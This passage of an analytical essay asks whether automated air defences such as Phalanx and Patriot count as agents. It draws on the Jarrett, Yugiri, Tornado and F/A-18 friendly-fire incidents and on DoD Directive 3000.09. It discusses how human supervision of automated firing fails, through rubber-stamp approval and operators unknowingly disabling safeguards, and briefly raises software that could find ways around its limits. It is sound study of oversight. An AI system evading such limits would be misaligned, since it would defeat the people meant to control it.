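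The sequence may be wrong. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the burst later that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. In this version, the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned of a missile that didn't exist. The Missouri launched chaff, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to it. In both accounts, the gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff.

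People had set the gun to fire without human approval, and it treated a cloud of chaff as a threat. Why it did so is unclear. Chaff soon drifts at about the speed of the wind, so it should be too slow to meet any sensible minimum speed. The radar may have misread its speed, the computer may have misapplied the limit, or somebody may have set the limit too low. The Department of Defense says only that the gun "malfunctioned", while an earlier edition, *TAB H*, used the word "anomaly". The stops that protect the gun's own ship did not protect the Missouri. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that Phalanx checks what is behind a target before it fires.

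The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific. A US Navy A-6E Intruder attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), published the day after the incident. In October, the Japanese investigation instead blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). NavWeaps adds that the gun was under manual control, and that the aircraft was still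 inside the engagement envelope (the limits within which the weapon may fire) when the officer gave the order.

Phalanx also contributed, because its radar had picked the aircraft. That was hardly an error by its own criteria, since The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the Intruder was approaching the ship at 700 feet and 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. Phalanx had no way to tell a tow plane from its target, so the crew had to make that distinction by waiting.

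How long they needed to wait is uncertain. American officials said the target trailed 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, which is roughly 25 seconds of flight. A Japanese official said 100 metres, which is little more than half a second. If he was right, probably no gunnery officer could have timed the order safely.

Similar mistakes have happened with guns that rely more on human operators. The NavWeaps essay gives a first-hand account of a 1967 incident aboard the destroyer USS Halsey Powell. The ship's gun-directing radar locked on to an aircraft's tow cable and crept along it towards the aircraft, a problem the operators had been warned about. A shell cut the cable about halfway along.

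In both the Jarrett and Yugiri accidents, the radar followed something it should have left alone. A person then ordered the shot on the Yugiri, but nobody did on the Jarrett. If firing without a human order is what makes something an agent, the Jarrett's gun was an agent and the Yugiri's wasn't, even though they were the same kind of machine and chose their targets in the same general way.

### The textbook definitions

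Computer scientists have offered several definitions of "agent" broad enough to include Phalanx. The best known is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), where an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Phalanx meets this definition with its radars and gun, and a thermostat meets it as easily. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser object that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every computer program is an agent. They also quote Russell and Norvig's caution that the notion is "a tool for analyzing systems" rather than a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

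The textbook's types of agent are more informative than its definition. A simple reflex agent responds only to what it senses now. A model-based agent also tracks things it can't currently sense. Goal-based agents consider which actions would lead to a goal, and utility-based agents also compare how good the possible results would be. The thermostat is a simple reflex agent. Phalanx is at least model-based, because it needs a missile's earlier positions to know whether the missile is closing. It is goal-based only if it uses its goal to choose between actions, which depends on its unpublished logic for ranking threats.

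Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of an agent that would exclude ordinary programs. It requires a system to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally change its next input, and because it runs once and stops. Phalanx meets every condition. It runs continuously, and its bullets and their effects appear on its radar. Its agenda came from its designers, which Franklin and Graesser allow.

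They also admit that a thermostat and a bacterium qualify, and accept this as a risk of proposing any definition. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of the AI textbook at artint.info, also treats the thermostat as an agent, with built-in preferences that it doesn't have to know about. If these writers are right, calling Phalanx an agent tells us very little about it.

Franklin and Graesser note that none of their example agents needs another entity to interpret and use its output. In semi-automatic mode, Phalanx's recommendation has no effect until a sailor acts on it, so the system as a whole looks less like an agent. But its tracking radar still turns to keep the target in view, which changes what it senses next. Franklin and Graesser allow agents inside agents, so the tracking loop could qualify on its own. The part of the Yugiri's system that followed the wrong object would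 then be an agent, although an officer decided to shoot.

They also cite Brustoloni, who separates regulation agents from planning and adaptive agents. A regulation agent reacts to each input as it comes, always has a response, and neither plans nor learns. On the public evidence, Phalanx fits this description fairly well, which puts it in the same class as the thermostat.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995) sets more demanding criteria. Its weaker notion of an agent requires autonomy, reactivity, social ability and pro-activeness. In automatic mode, Phalanx is autonomous and reactive, because it operates without direct human intervention and responds quickly to changes. Its social ability is limited. It displays recommendations to sailors and exchanges tracks with a ship's command system, but it ignores the one signal a friendly aircraft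 could use to identify itself.

Pro-activeness is the main difficulty. It means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal rather than just responding to events. Phalanx keeps searching when the sky is empty, which is a sort of initiative, but it never does anything about a missile that hasn't arrived. A simple thermostat seems to fail here too, and it doesn't communicate with anyone. Franklin and Graesser's table describes a goal-oriented agent as one that "does not simply act in response to the environment", and they say that every agent under their definition has this property, but it is hard to see how their thermostat could.

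In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders say an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, which is true of both the gun and the thermostat. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside event directly causing the change. Phalanx does this whenever its radar sweeps an empty sky or its computer estimates where a target has moved between sweeps. A thermostat made from a bending metal strip does not, although one with a clock might.

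Adaptability means that experience can change the rules by which the system moves from one state to another. Phalanx appears to fail this test, because correcting its aim changes where it points but not the rule for making corrections. But Floridi and Sanders make the answer depend on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to record. If an observer records only the missile's position and the gun's angle, the gun seems to change its rule after a miss, because the same position now produces a different angle. An engineer who can also see the stored correction finds that the rule never changed.

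Floridi and Sanders can accept both answers. Someone who wants to know whether the gun learns should prefer the engineer's answer, because it also predicts what happens in the next engagement. The public sources don't report that the correction carries over, and if it doesn't, the gun will start again with its old aim. To clearly count as learning, the gun would have to rewrite its own criteria for judging threats after an accident like the Jarrett's.

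Phalanx therefore fits only the loosest categories of agent, which also include the thermostat. It is more agent-like than a thermostat mainly because it has a memory and stays active when nothing is happening, and both differences are modest. AI safety writers usually set stricter criteria, such as planning and awareness of one's own situation.

### Agents as subordinates

Another case for calling weapons agents depends less on how they work. Adam Elkus, a doctoral student in computational social science, makes it in *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks. He thinks that "autonomy" has too many meanings to be useful in military arguments, and that people are really asking whether a machine will do something they don't want and who will answer for it if it does. Those are questions about delegation, which officers deal with every day when they decide how much to leave to a subordinate.

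Elkus also argues that simple programs are not necessarily safe. A program that weighs alternatives might choose something its owners dislike, but a fixed script may do worse in a situation the programmer never imagined. The Jarrett's burst may be an example, if the fault was in the rules and not the hardware. Elkus's vocabulary is useful for asking, for example, who gave the gun authority to fire with a battleship beyond the chaff, and for how long.

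Phalanx is less like a subordinate in other ways. A sailor on the Jarrett's gun could have noticed the Missouri behind the chaff, queried the order or explained the shot afterwards. Elkus mentions the principal-agent problem from economics, which concerns how people can come to regret trusting someone else to act for them, often because the agent has interests of its own. Phalanx has no known interests, but it acts on information that its principals can't check in time, so part of the problem remains.

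Franklin and Graesser distinguish two ordinary uses of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They think the second requires the first. Elkus's argument is mostly about the second, and it shows that a captain who selects automatic mode has delegated a decision and should treat it that way. But people also delegate to devices that nobody would call agents. A bank relies on a time lock to protect its money overnight, and a manager who sets the wrong hour is responsible for the result. Delegating a decision to Phalanx doesn't show that the gun pursues a goal in any richer sense than the lock does, though the feedback it uses to aim is some evidence of this.

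In 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted defences that identify a threat and then select the right interceptor automatically. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* cites Phalanx as a precedent but notes that a ship in open water is unlikely to hit bystanders. The system Gainey described would have a larger action space than Phalanx because it would choose between weapons, and over land friendly aircraft would often be in the same airspace.

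## Patriot: two operating modes and the shootdowns of 2003

Patriot already operates in the conditions that make Gainey's proposal risky, because it is based on land and friendly aircraft fly through the airspace it covers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. It seems a soldier approved the launch that hit the Tornado, but nobody meant to order the one that hit the F/A-18.

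### The battery and its missiles

Phalanx fits on a single mount, whereas a Patriot battery fills several vehicles. *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the main parts. The radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can search one part of the sky while following objects in another. It can track and rank more than 100 potential targets at ranges of over 100 kilometres. The control station, which typically holds three operators, is the only crewed part of the battery. Each launcher carries 4 to 16 interceptor missiles, depending on the type, and can be ready to fire in under nine seconds.

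A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries through a soldier called the tactical director. An Air Force command above the battalion decides who has authority to engage.

Patriot fires two families of interceptor missile. PAC-2 (Patriot Advanced Capability) missiles explode near their target. The smaller PAC-3 missiles are mainly for use against ballistic missiles, which they destroy by hitting them. In flight, an interceptor sends data back to the radar, which helps guide it. According to Hawley, the PAC-3 also uses its own seeker as it approaches the target.

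That seeker makes the PAC-3 a second candidate for agency, separate from the battery that launched it. The battery picks a track and sends the missile towards it. Near the end of the flight, the missile senses a target itself and steers onto it, much as the homing torpedo did. The equipment that challenges aircraft to identify themselves stays on the ground.

### One engagement in each mode

Suppose the radar detects a fast object descending steeply. In both modes, the computer starts tracking it and compares its flight path with those of aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. The computer also sends a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge and notes whether the object replies. The next step depends on the mode, as Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle shows.

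| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the track | Computer | Computer |
| Add outside information, such as a call from headquarters | Crew | Crew, if they have time |
| Decide to fire | Crew | Computer, unless the crew halts it |
| Abort the missile in flight | Crew | Crew |

The modes differ most when the crew does nothing, which prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode and permits one in automatic mode. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the first management by consent and the second management by exception. Patriot also has a separate identification setting, which can be automatic or manual, so a report that a battery was "on automatic" may leave it unclear which setting was automatic.

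An illustrative calculation shows why anyone would want a computer to fire. Suppose radar detects a ballistic missile 90 kilometres away, falling at 1,500 metres per second, and the crew wants to hit it at 15 kilometres. The missile will reach that point in 50 seconds. If the interceptor takes 20 seconds to get there, it must launch within 30 seconds of detection. If the computer needs 10 seconds to classify the track, the crew has 20 seconds to decide. That is enough for one missile, but if five arrive together, the crew has four seconds for each.

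### Logic from another war

Patriot's automatic mode took its rules from Safeguard, a 1970s system. Hawley says that once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer mostly ran the battle. He thinks that was reasonable for a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where failing to fire would have been disastrous and there was little else to hit.

The Army in effect kept Safeguard's policy for Patriot, which operates lower down, where the sky is cluttered and mistakes in classifying a track are much more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. Operators can watch the whole process and stop it, but they have few "decision leverage points", his term for places in the sequence where they can influence how the computer decides. One such place might be a pause in which the computer requested confirmation from a second radar.

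Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984. Those studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were brittle, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because Safeguard's logic was available and somebody might want it during a large Cold War attack.

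The Army changed its mind during the Gulf War of 1991, when semi-automatic mode did not give enough support against Scuds and crews switched to automatic. The number of Scuds they stopped has long been disputed, but the Army came home pleased with the system and, in Hawley's view, far too trusting of it. There had been warnings, including crews' stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* also acknowledges that Patriots fired at targets that did not exist.

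Patriot also failed to fire when it should have. In the last days of that war, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts the Army's finding that a timing error had built up in the computer while it ran continuously for a long time. Small timing errors matter because a missile travelling at 1,700 metres per second covers more than half a kilometre in a third of a second. Technicians knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

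The failure at Dhahran bears on whether Patriot has a self-model. A controller that recorded its own clock's drift and corrected for it would have at least a minimal self-model, like the one a thermostat with a calibration figure might have. Patriot's computer evidently did not allow for the drift.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second aircraft at about 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent, and killed both men aboard.

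The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They checked for an IFF reply, got none, and launched in self-defence. The board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

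Several failures had led to that symbol. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. A working encrypted reply would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

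The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer was firing by itself. The word could easily lead readers to think that the Patriot shot down the Tornado in automatic mode.

The battery's mode is a little uncertain. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that it needed human approval for each engagement and that the operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. The MIT slides suggest the opposite, but report only that people "believed" the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. Scharre's version fits the British account better, because in that account the crew launched the missile. Part of the confusion may come from how crews could use the modes. Hawley describes batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which suggests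 that a battery might engage one class of target automatically while requiring approval for others.

Estimates of how long the crew had to decide also differ. The British board put it at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. Neither source specifies when the count starts, so both figures could be right. The board added that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

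Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that destroyed its radar. Nobody was hurt. The pilot made this mistake despite being able to plan, reflect and ask questions over the radio, so those abilities do not prevent this kind of error.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, the batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. A computer could then select a track, but no missile would leave until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". That step was also a routine part of getting prepared, so a person could take it without meaning to fire at anything, even though the arrangement appeared to require human approval for every shot.

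On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that wasn't there. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding adds that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries prepared to engage, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

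When the interceptor missile neared the predicted meeting point and deployed its seeker, it encountered an F/A-18 rather than a ballistic missile. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying the jet back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. He noticed the missile and tried to dodge it, according to The National Interest's *Fact*, but it killed him.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the official summary, two batteries misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers broke standard launch procedures. The summary did not describe the breach. Hawley insists that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true, since training can encourage habits that the written procedures forbid.

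An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which it thought he had enough evidence to do. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile usually arrives too quickly for crews to request permission. An Army briefing that summer recommended operating the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

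### Two in eleven

Hawley reports two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 ballistic-missile engagements. His earlier report gives a more exact breakdown. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in all, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding arrives at 25 per cent by counting three incidents in 12 engagements, apparently including the F-16, although Patriot did not fire at it.

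These percentages make Patriot's classification look worse than it was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same month. Two wrong shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. Because there were only nine real missiles, even mistakes this rare could make up a large share of the launches.

A system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. If it also detected all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The same system would raise none of these false alarms above the atmosphere in a nuclear war, where there would be no friendly flights to mistake. The rules Patriot inherited could therefore have been sound for Safeguard but dangerous in Kuwait.

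The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, crediting it with eight successful engagements of ballistic missiles and a ninth probable one. It was much less happy with the IFF equipment, whose poor performance had been obvious in training exercises for years. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a month of scattered attacks among thousands of friendly aircraft.

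### Who fired?

If Scharre is right about the mode, the battery that hit the Tornado was a tool in the sense used here, because the launch depended on its user's decision. It also resembles what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a tool, since it gave a recommendation and left the action to the crew, who fired.

The crew chose to destroy what their display showed, but the display was wrong, so they did not choose to destroy a Tornado. Similarly, when a pharmacist fills a prescription from a bottle mislabelled at the factory, the pharmacist hands over the medicine, but the factory made the important mistake. Ding traces Patriot's mistakes to its development, when the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, settled the requirements early and heard from soldiers only when it was too late to change much. He also cites Scharre's finding that testers had already seen Patriot confuse aircraft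 with anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody corrected the problem or told the crews about it in training.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a harder case. The tactical director ordered the batteries' crews to bring the launchers to ready, and they did, but he did not order them to shoot. If something is an agent when it acts without an instruction to fire, the interceptor system was the agent here, and this shootdown was the clearest example of it acting as one.

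One can resist this by comparing the launch to a flood. Suppose a plumber turns the water back on at the mains, not knowing that someone has left a tap open upstairs. Neither person meant to flood the house, but nobody concludes that the tap did it. Automatic mode was like the open tap, and the director taking the launchers off standby was like the plumber turning the water back on.

The comparison with a tap shows that an outcome can occur without any person or machine intending it. But unlike a tap, which doesn't sort what comes through it, the Patriot computer had assigned a class to a track, matched it against rules for firing and launched an interceptor missile towards a calculated point. It would have done the same if the director had meant to give an order to fire. So the director's lack of intent to fire adds nothing to the case for calling Patriot an agent. Any such case has to rest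 on how the system selected its target, and it selected tracks in both modes.

The effect of the director's order also depended on which mode the batteries were in. In semi-automatic mode, the order would have been a sensible precaution. But he was wrong about the mode, and the computer had no way to notice his mistake. A human subordinate might have asked whether he really wanted them to fire. To ask that, the computer would have needed to represent what the director was trying to achieve, and nothing in the accounts of that night suggests that it did.

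### The missile that was not there

Scheffler objected that a cat can be after a mouse when there is no mouse. The F/A-18 shootdown is a real case of this for the Patriot battery, which was after a ballistic missile that did not exist, but not for the interceptor missile, which was homing on a real aircraft.

According to Hawley, the Patriot battery engaged a ballistic missile that did not exist. It is natural to say that the battery was trying to stop a missile, even though there was none. The track in its computer explains what it did, whether or not the track corresponded to anything in the sky.

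For the first part of its flight, the PAC-3 missile had no target of its own. Its seeker then found a real object, White's F/A-18, and the missile steered to hit it, apparently continuing to follow when White tried to get away. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, it was then seeking his aircraft. Babcock and McShea hold that guidance comes from something larger outside the thing guided. They could say that the battery guided the missile for most of the flight and the aircraft guided it at the end.

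The PAC-3 was always going to pursue whatever its seeker picked out near the meeting point, and an aircraft was there instead of a warhead. It would therefore be misleading to say that the missile changed its mind. Because it pursued something so unlike a ballistic missile, "it seeks ballistic missiles" describes what its designers hoped for better than it describes the missile itself. A pilot sent to intercept a ballistic missile would have turned away from a friendly jet.

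The sources do not quite agree that the target was missing. In 2007, Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that the track was false and that the aircraft was merely in the wrong place. If the system misclassified the F/A-18, the battery had a real target and misidentified it, as with the Tornado. Ding's explanation that the radars produced the false tracks while following a real aircraft could reconcile the two accounts, but he does not identify that aircraft as White's.

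The objection holds either way, since Patriots had already fired at targets that weren't there in 1991. A battery is better described as pursuing a track than an object. This makes its goal thin, and makes it harder to say that a battery ever "decided to shoot down" either aircraft, because nothing inside it represented its target as an aircraft.

### Supervisors who approve everything

Hawley claims that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. If he is right, the distinction between Patriot's two modes matters less than the table above suggests.

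He has a good deal of evidence for it. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. After 1991 it gave them less training and put less experienced people at the controls. The training was mostly rote drills, and the Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained so poorly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at monitoring a machine that is almost always right, and even worse at taking over from it suddenly.

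If the computer recommends a wrong shot on a fraction *e* of tracks, and the crew catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes, then wrong shots occur on a fraction *e*(1 − *c*) of tracks. If the crew catches none, the rate stays at *e*, the same as in automatic mode with no one intervening, and requiring the crew's approval would have changed only who pressed the button.

Even a crew with a *c* of zero takes time to answer, however, and time can be valuable. The British board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. A careless operator who dithered would therefore have done better than the computer, and better than the well-drilled operator who fired promptly. Human approval can be useful without any good human judgement behind it, as long as the target really is an aircraft that will soon fly differently. (Against a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed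 the crew.)

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Hawley's claim less well than the Tornado shootdown does, because no operator approved a bad recommendation. The launchers were on standby, which kept the computer from firing, until people took them off standby by mistake. A badly trained chain of command can be worse than full automation, because its members can disable safeguards without realizing it.

Better training may not solve the problem either. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system's classification reliably. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a symbol, no IFF reply and poor communications. An expert might have guessed that Iraq was unlikely to have such a missile, but could not have seen the aircraft. If Ding is right, *c* depends on the information available to the crew as well as on how well they think,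 and even a highly trained crew is close to being a formality when its display is misleading. Hawley partly concedes this when he admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for this job.

His later observations support the more pessimistic reading. The Army revised the software and tested it with soldiers in 2006, but conditions like those of 2003 kept recurring, along with simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. In 2017 he reported that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

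If a system is a tool whenever a user really decides each shot, Hawley's claim has the odd consequence that better training could turn Patriot into a tool without any change to its code. That is fine if "tool" describes how people use a system, but then calling Patriot a tool doesn't help determine whether it plans or has a model of itself, since crew training changes neither.

### How armies use it now

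The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that Patriot still has an automatic mode, but that the US Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents. This is the best recent statement available, though it isn't the Army's own. The Army supplied figures elsewhere in the report, but the Service credits its description of Patriot to Janes, a defence intelligence company, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group. The Service doesn't cite an order or give a date for the change.

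Other armies may operate their air defences differently. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Kyiv Post relayed Times of London reporting on Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf. According to that reporting, Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover, whereas Ukrainian crews stayed at their posts and controlled engagements by hand.

The evidence for this is thin. The Kyiv Post cites unnamed analysts for the contrast and says they "suggest" that it may explain why Gulf forces fired so many interceptor missiles. It doesn't say which countries' crews were involved, how often they did it or which settings they used. The Ukrainian officers quoted had an interest in showing that their methods were better, because their government was offering its expertise to the Gulf states at the time.

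The same article mentions that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March, which a Ukrainian officer calls negligence. It does not identify the weapon or its mode. The remark about crews taking cover comes a few lines later, but the article does not report that automatic mode played any part in the loss.

If the Congressional Research Service is right, the Army has gone against part of Hawley's advice. He wanted far more careful supervision but never wanted to abolish automation. He thinks engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly, and that semi-automatic mode does not give enough help. He expects that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that insists on approving everything. The Army may have decided that it prefers this risk to that of shooting down another Tornado. Or it may have found a way to avoid the problem, since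 it has changed Patriot's software and chain of command several times since 2003.

Ukrainian practice, if the Kyiv Post describes it correctly, counts against Hawley's argument where it should be strongest. Newer Russian ballistic missiles follow complicated paths to disguise their targets, so Ukrainian operators often turn off automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment to engage. They also use Patriot in ways its designers did not plan for. In May 2023, in an ambush planned entirely by humans, one crew moved its battery close to the Russian border, attacked aircraft that were launching glide bombs, and shot down three jets and two helicopters.

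But an operator who fires "by hand" probably still relies on the computer. Even in semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies the track and recommends a response, and no operator could calculate an intercept in the time available. Hawley's argument is stronger for these calculations than for the decision to fire, which a skilled crew may still have time to make.

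## How weapons rules classify automated defences

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies a weapon by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An operator who only approves a computer's recommendation can therefore change the weapon's class without doing any of the calculations. The directive replaced a 2012 version.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines target selection as identifying a particular target, or a particular group of targets, for engagement. Neither definition mentions agents, goals, planning or self-models.

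A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its computer may find, identify and rank potential targets, choose when to fire and steer the munition. Homing missiles fired at a chosen ship or aircraft are also semi-autonomous. When a missile finds its target only after launch, the directive relies on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Such tactics should prevent accidents like the one that killed Lieutenant White, in which the missile's seeker switched on and found an aircraft that nobody had selected.

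Under the directive, the operator has to select a specific target or target group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a target group, but a type of aircraft does not. An officer who sets a battery to shoot any ballistic missile therefore hasn't selected a target in the directive's sense, and neither have the engineers who wrote the criteria for recognising such missiles. This rules out the argument that people chose the target years earlier, when they described a class of objects.

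The directive does not cover mines or unguided munitions. It excludes mines even though a buried landmine would seem to fit the main definition, because nobody picks its victim. The exclusion for unguided munitions presumably applies to Phalanx's bullets but not to the gun, which selects the targets.

### The exception for local defence

In their automatic modes, Phalanx and Patriot appear to be operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Such weapons must be designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed. A crew may have that control but too little time to use it sensibly, as was probably the case on the Gravely.

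Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some operator-supervised defences can skip this senior review, though they still need legal review, testing and approval through ordinary channels. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, its targets, the place it defends and how it is supervised.

The system's purpose must be local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive doesn't define these terms. A time-critical attack is presumably one that leaves too little time for a person to handle it, such as a missile seconds from a ship. A saturation attack is presumably one with too many weapons to handle at once, so several ballistic missiles arriving together might saturate a Patriot crew.

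The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies. An aircraft is also equipment, but it may carry a pilot, and the exception doesn't distinguish crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones. The wording before 2023, which ruled out selecting humans as targets, left much the same doubt, since a battery could select a bomber without selecting its pilot.

The weapon must defend either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard. Phalanx on a destroyer clearly qualifies, as does a Patriot battery guarding an air base. The 2023 version also allows the weapon to be elsewhere, connected by a network to the place it protects. But if an American crew copied the Ukrainian ambush of May 2023 with its battery in automatic mode, that would be hard to call local defence. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside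 these conditions.

The last condition is that the weapon be operator-supervised, so a gun that nobody could switch off would not qualify even if it met the others.

The 2023 directive added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It keeps the conditions on supervision and materiel targets, but drops the requirement that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot. The new exemption also weakens the rationale for the original one, which let machines fire quickly when people's lives were at stake.

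None of these conditions concerns how the weapon reaches its decisions. The Navy could replace Phalanx's targeting rules with software that planned a whole battle and represented its own chances of destruction, and the gun could still qualify for the exemption. The directive requires extra testing for weapons that use AI, but using AI doesn't by itself remove the exemption. The exemption is therefore limited by use rather than by type of machine. That is sensible for a machine that can't do much beyond its intended use, but it would be less reassuring for software that could find ways around its limits.

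Patriot raises a further problem because it can either fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if their users don't intend them to operate autonomously in any mode. A new weapon like Patriot would therefore probably have to rely on the local-defence exception, even if its crews usually approved every shot. But the US Army reportedly no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, so one could argue that it no longer intends the system to operate autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate without an operator's approval and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

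These definitions may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but no revision seems to have been published yet, which would leave the 2023 wording in force. CSIS wants the new version to treat a whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would make it even harder to draw a boundary around the part that fires.

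### Target profiles and higher-level intent

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons much as the United States does. Its 2021 position describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". For Phalanx, the profile is an approaching object that could hit the ship and whose speed is within set limits.

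The ICRC adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons in much the same way. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic knows roughly where it will fire, because the gun's range is short, but does not know what it will fire at.

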